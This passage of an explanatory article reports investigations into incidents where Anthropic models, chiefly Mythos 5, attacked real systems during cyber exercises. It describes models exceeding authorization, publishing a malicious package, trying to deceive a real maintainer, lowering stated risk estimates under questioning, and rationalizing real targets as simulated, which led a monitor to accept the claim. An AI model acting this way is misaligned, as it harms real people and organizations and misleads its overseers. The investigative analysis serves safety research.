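| The model's own reasoning, by starting it with a chosen sentence (a prefill) | Whether a conclusion changes the action |

If a prefill stops the attack but new evidence does not, the model is probably failing to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. The method is inherently limited because the model still reads all its earlier actions in the transcript, and some of the harmful continuations may simply follow their pattern.

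Investigators also used follow-up questions, mostly about whether the target was real and whether the model was causing harm.

### Mythos 5: doubts that did not change its actions

Mythos 5 could usually recognize signs of a real system when it saw them out of context. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only three actions, about 1% of the total. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and did not address whether the output was real for 27%.

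These two figures are not directly comparable, because the copies had to answer a direct question and had not read the prompt's statement about internet access. A model that has read that statement should give less weight to realistic details, because a good simulation contains them too.

But enough evidence should eventually outweigh the prompt. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything was simulated, and each output was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Seven independent outputs would make the odds roughly even, and 14 would make them about 165 to 1 in favor of a real system. Outputs from one environment are not independent, so more would be needed, but the run contained nearly 1,900 actions.

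The model's answers to follow-up questions moved in the opposite direction. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. The software had meanwhile replaced the earlier transcript with a summary to save space. After a second summary, the share rose to about 40%, so what the summaries kept or left out may also have affected the answers.

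Anthropic then tested whether stronger evidence that the target was real would change the model's actions. At action 67, when the model was about to commit to its plan, investigators added realistic details to the previous tool output. The share of continuations stating that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of actions against the original targets stayed near 45%. One continuation read, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

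That looks like a decision failure, because the evidence affected what the model wrote but not what it did. However, the 88% includes hedged statements. When investigators asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged this in only 17% of answers after the realism cues and 10% without them. Those figures combine answers from action 67 and an earlier point in the transcript, and their margins of error overlap.

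The model changed its actions when a line in the tool output stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. It never continued with its original route, and in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

The two counterfactual tests give different labels depending on how the model had represented its target before that line appeared:

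| The model represented the target as | Would it act well on a correct description? | Would a competent agent act well on the model's description? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Yes, as the unambiguous line suggests | No | Perception failure |
| Possibly real | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, by stopping or checking | Undetermined |
| Real | No, because it already had one and attacked | Yes, by stopping | Decision failure |

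The evidence best fits the model having represented the target as "possibly real". That possibility sometimes appeared in the reasoning trace, and the unambiguous line would have added no information if the model had already represented the target as definitely real. But the line also made it much harder to write a plausible excuse for continuing, and it may have stopped the attack for that reason rather than by supplying information.

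If the model did represent the target as possibly real, it would stop only when nearly certain the target was real. The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. If attacking a real company is 100 times as bad as needlessly abandoning an exercise, the model should continue only when the chance of a real target is below about 1%. In one follow-up exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less without new evidence.

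In 56% of cases where the model admitted some possibility of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it fell back on claiming that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

Momentum from earlier actions also contributed. Anthropic inserted a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Share of reruns that stopped |
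|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the transcript three turns later, so the model could read it, but the model gave it less weight. Investigators saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

### The internal research model: a wrong conclusion from mixed evidence

The internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether it had reached the real internet. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica. Some of its evidence supported this conclusion, since a well-known public data store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast.

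Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 66% of it real. In its reasoning at the time, the model had judged 31% real, 38% simulated and 24% ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, partly because these figures cover only the period when the model was investigating the question. When investigators reran that period, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

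Later, the model recognized a real company's name and stopped. Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign in July. Resampling suggests the stop was partly luck, because only 5.5% of reruns from that point stopped within ten actions.

| Edit | Share of reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company name and other details made to look fictional | 0% |
| Reasoning made to state that the environment is simulated | 0% |
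| Reasoning made to start with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning made to state that the target is real | 100% |

The neutral sentence, used as a control, raised the stopping rate by 8.5 points, so inserting any sentence may have had some effect. But most of the rise to 100% came from the statement that the target was real. The model acted well on that conclusion but usually failed to reach it from the evidence. This points to a perception failure at the second of Endsley's levels, comprehending what the evidence means.

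However, a prefill is a strong intervention because it puts the conclusion in the model's own words, and a language model tends to continue consistently with what it has just written. It therefore shows that the model could act on the conclusion, but not that it would have done so if it had been given better evidence instead.

The 5.5% rate does not show how long the attack would have lasted. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time and within 500 about 94% of the time. If it kept repeating the same reasoning, it might never stop. Anthropic is unsure which case is closer to the truth.

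Two other experiments suggest that the need to finish the task influenced the model's conclusion. When investigators gave it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it didn't attack anything, but it always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. When they gave it a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, an option the original prompt did not offer, it always quit within four turns of losing its original target.

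### Opus 4.7: a real target and an assumed permission

When investigators asked Opus 4.7 during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time and was otherwise unsure. But it also answered yes 75% of the time when they asked whether it had authorization. It treated the company as part of the exercise because the site was reachable and had the right name.

Anthropic added different cues to the transcript to find out which assumption mattered:

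| Added text | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, bypass a login or scan | Total acting against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 68.7% |
| Record showing a business registered for years | 50.0% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| Banner stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 22.9% |
| User's note prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The business record had almost no effect, but it contained little that the model had not already stated. Cues about permission sharply changed the model's actions.

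The fact that should have changed the model's actions was that nobody had given permission for the attack. If that is the hazard, the first counterfactual test suggests a perception failure, because the model mostly stopped once it had the correct information. The incident would be a decision failure if the hazard were that the company was real, because the model represented that fact and attacked anyway. But a real target is not always off limits, since companies hire security testers to attack their systems.

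In the second test, investigators asked the model an open question about what the system was, and it gave an average probability of 25% to a real company unrelated to the exercise. A competent agent would not attack at those odds without checking. But the model's reasoning included questions about ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns. The model had enough information to justify checking, so its failure to check was also a decision failure.

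Investigators followed up by asking the model who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems. The model conceded every time that it had no authorization. This shows that it could work out the answer, but the questions themselves pointed to the problem.

Anthropic has studied the early Opus 4.6 version much less. The model never called the environment simulated in its reasoning. It described its targets as part of the exercise in 87% of passages and raised the possibility of an unrelated organization in 1%. It also tried to abort the task eight times. Without resampling, there is no good basis for classifying this case as a perception failure or a decision failure.

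### What the activations added

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to translate Mythos 5's activations. In 234 actions, the model referred to its environment as simulated. For 44 of those actions (19%), the translations contained a signal that the environment was real, although the surrounding text did not question the simulation.

The template lens gave a similar hint. The model wrote no hedging words in the sentences that described the environment as simulated, but representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were elevated at 11.6% of positions there, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

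Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence of unwritten doubts. For instance, "real" can mean several things. One translation mentioned that a real payment page had loaded, which might mean only that it was not an error page. The assessment also does not compare the 19% with the rate in exercises that were simulated. The hedging result has a control, but the difference is 3.4 percentage points, and the hedges could concern something other than whether the internet was real.

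Other translations seemed to describe rationalization. Investigators looked at 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the translations repeatedly contained phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these translations may simply describe the text, since the model was arguing that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterward.

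For the internal research model, the same signal appeared in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but then continued with its task. The signal did not appear reliably in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison does not rule out the benign reading either, because the answers where the model stopped contained no argument for continuing.

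The published tests did not change the activations, so even a genuine "real" signal would show only that Mythos 5 had encoded the information.

### Biased reasoning as a case between perception and decision

In a modular pipeline, the detector's output affects the planner, but the planner does not usually change the detector's labels. In biased reasoning, the aim of completing a task also affects what the model concludes about its situation, as if a car's planner could relabel a pedestrian as litter whenever braking would delay the journey.

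The resulting description is wrong, so the failure looks like one of perception. But a better sensor would not help much, because the model could explain away the new evidence too. For example, when security companies' scanners installed Mythos 5's package, the model treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

Two simpler explanations could account for an honest mistake without any influence from the task. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may bias the models toward concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Mythos 5 may also have repeated "simulated" because its transcript already contained many statements to that effect.

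A general expectation of simulations does not easily explain why Mythos 5 acknowledged real-world effects less often after committing to its plan. Repetition could explain that, but not why the model acknowledged harm more often when investigators described the question as a private note that operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13%). Investigators could separate the explanations further with exercises in which calling the environment real would help the model finish the task. If the model still tended to call the environment simulated, the cause would probably be its training or repetition rather than an incentive to finish the task.

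A training experiment offers some support for the idea that the task influences how a model reads evidence. Anthropic gave a partly trained version of Mythos 5 more practice in environments designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Its average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same point without the broader set of environments, scored about 4.1. At least some of the extra practice taught the model when to stop rather than how to recognize real systems, yet the practice also improved how the model read evidence. The comparison used only 12 scenarios, and another model graded the results.

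The Anthropic monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the trace and about 50% when it did not. The July report had also relied on the trace.

### A second investigation by the UK's AI Security Institute

AISI's separate incident provides a partial check on these findings. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it tried to deceive the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer was a real person, but the model had described them as simulated.

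Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary that the model used to continue its work. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise. With about four of these, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every simulated run. After they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

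This is stronger evidence of a decision failure than the results at action 67, because the model could state the correct conclusion and attacked anyway. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, the unambiguous line stopped Mythos 5. The difference may be due to position, since that line was in the latest tool output, while AISI's edits were in a summary of earlier work. The scope reminders were also less effective when they were not the last thing the model had read.

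Asking a model about a harm may also draw its attention to something it had not considered, which would explain part of the gap between its answers and its actions. Across the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, the reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked. In the other runs, the model may have been able to recognize the hazard but never raised the question of harm, which is closer to a driver looking toward a motorcycle and failing to see it.

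The researchers also identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the maintainer was an AI because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Every invalid argument they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. Random carelessness would have produced errors in both directions, but a general expectation of simulations could also explain why the errors all favored the same conclusion.

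### How far to trust the findings

Language models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check all of their judgments by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions similarly. This reasoning supports results such as the rise from 11% to 88% after realism cues were added. It applies less well to the comparison of 79% with 1%, because one figure comes from a model's answers to a direct question and the other from a classification of its unprompted reasoning.

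Absolute rates also depend on what counts as an attack. In one experiment, Mythos 5 acted against its original targets in about 45% of continuations from action 67. Another experiment sampled only the next turn from the same point, and Mythos 5 proceeded about 77% of the time.

The wording of questions also matters. Investigators pointed out to the internal research model that it had accepted evidence of a simulation and explained away evidence of a real internet, then asked whether it had been biased. It conceded at least some bias every time, but the investigators had already made the case for bias in the question. In AISI's tests, six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

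Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 simulated exercises modeled on the incidents. In all of those cases, it treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. The exercises show that the model was willing to act on that conclusion. But because the conclusion was correct, they cannot show how often the model would wrongly reach it on the real internet.

Anthropic was also investigating its own product, and it chose which points to resample, which questions to ask and which transcripts to release. Its July explanation was more comfortable for the company because it put most of the fault on the test setup. In its less flattering September assessment, Anthropic conceded that leaving some of the limit-setting environments out of Mythos 5's training was probably a mistake. That concession makes the assessment more credible, but an outside review is still needed.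 Outsiders can check Anthropic's reading of the trace against the redacted transcript it published of the Mythos 5 incident, but they would need access to the model to repeat the resampling or inspect the activations.

AISI had unredacted transcripts and ran its own experiments, though the two groups discussed their findings as they worked. Anthropic has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access for an initial eight weeks to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR had not published its findings on these incidents by early December 2026.

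The terms of such a review affect how independent it is. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different Anthropic document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from that document, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication review.
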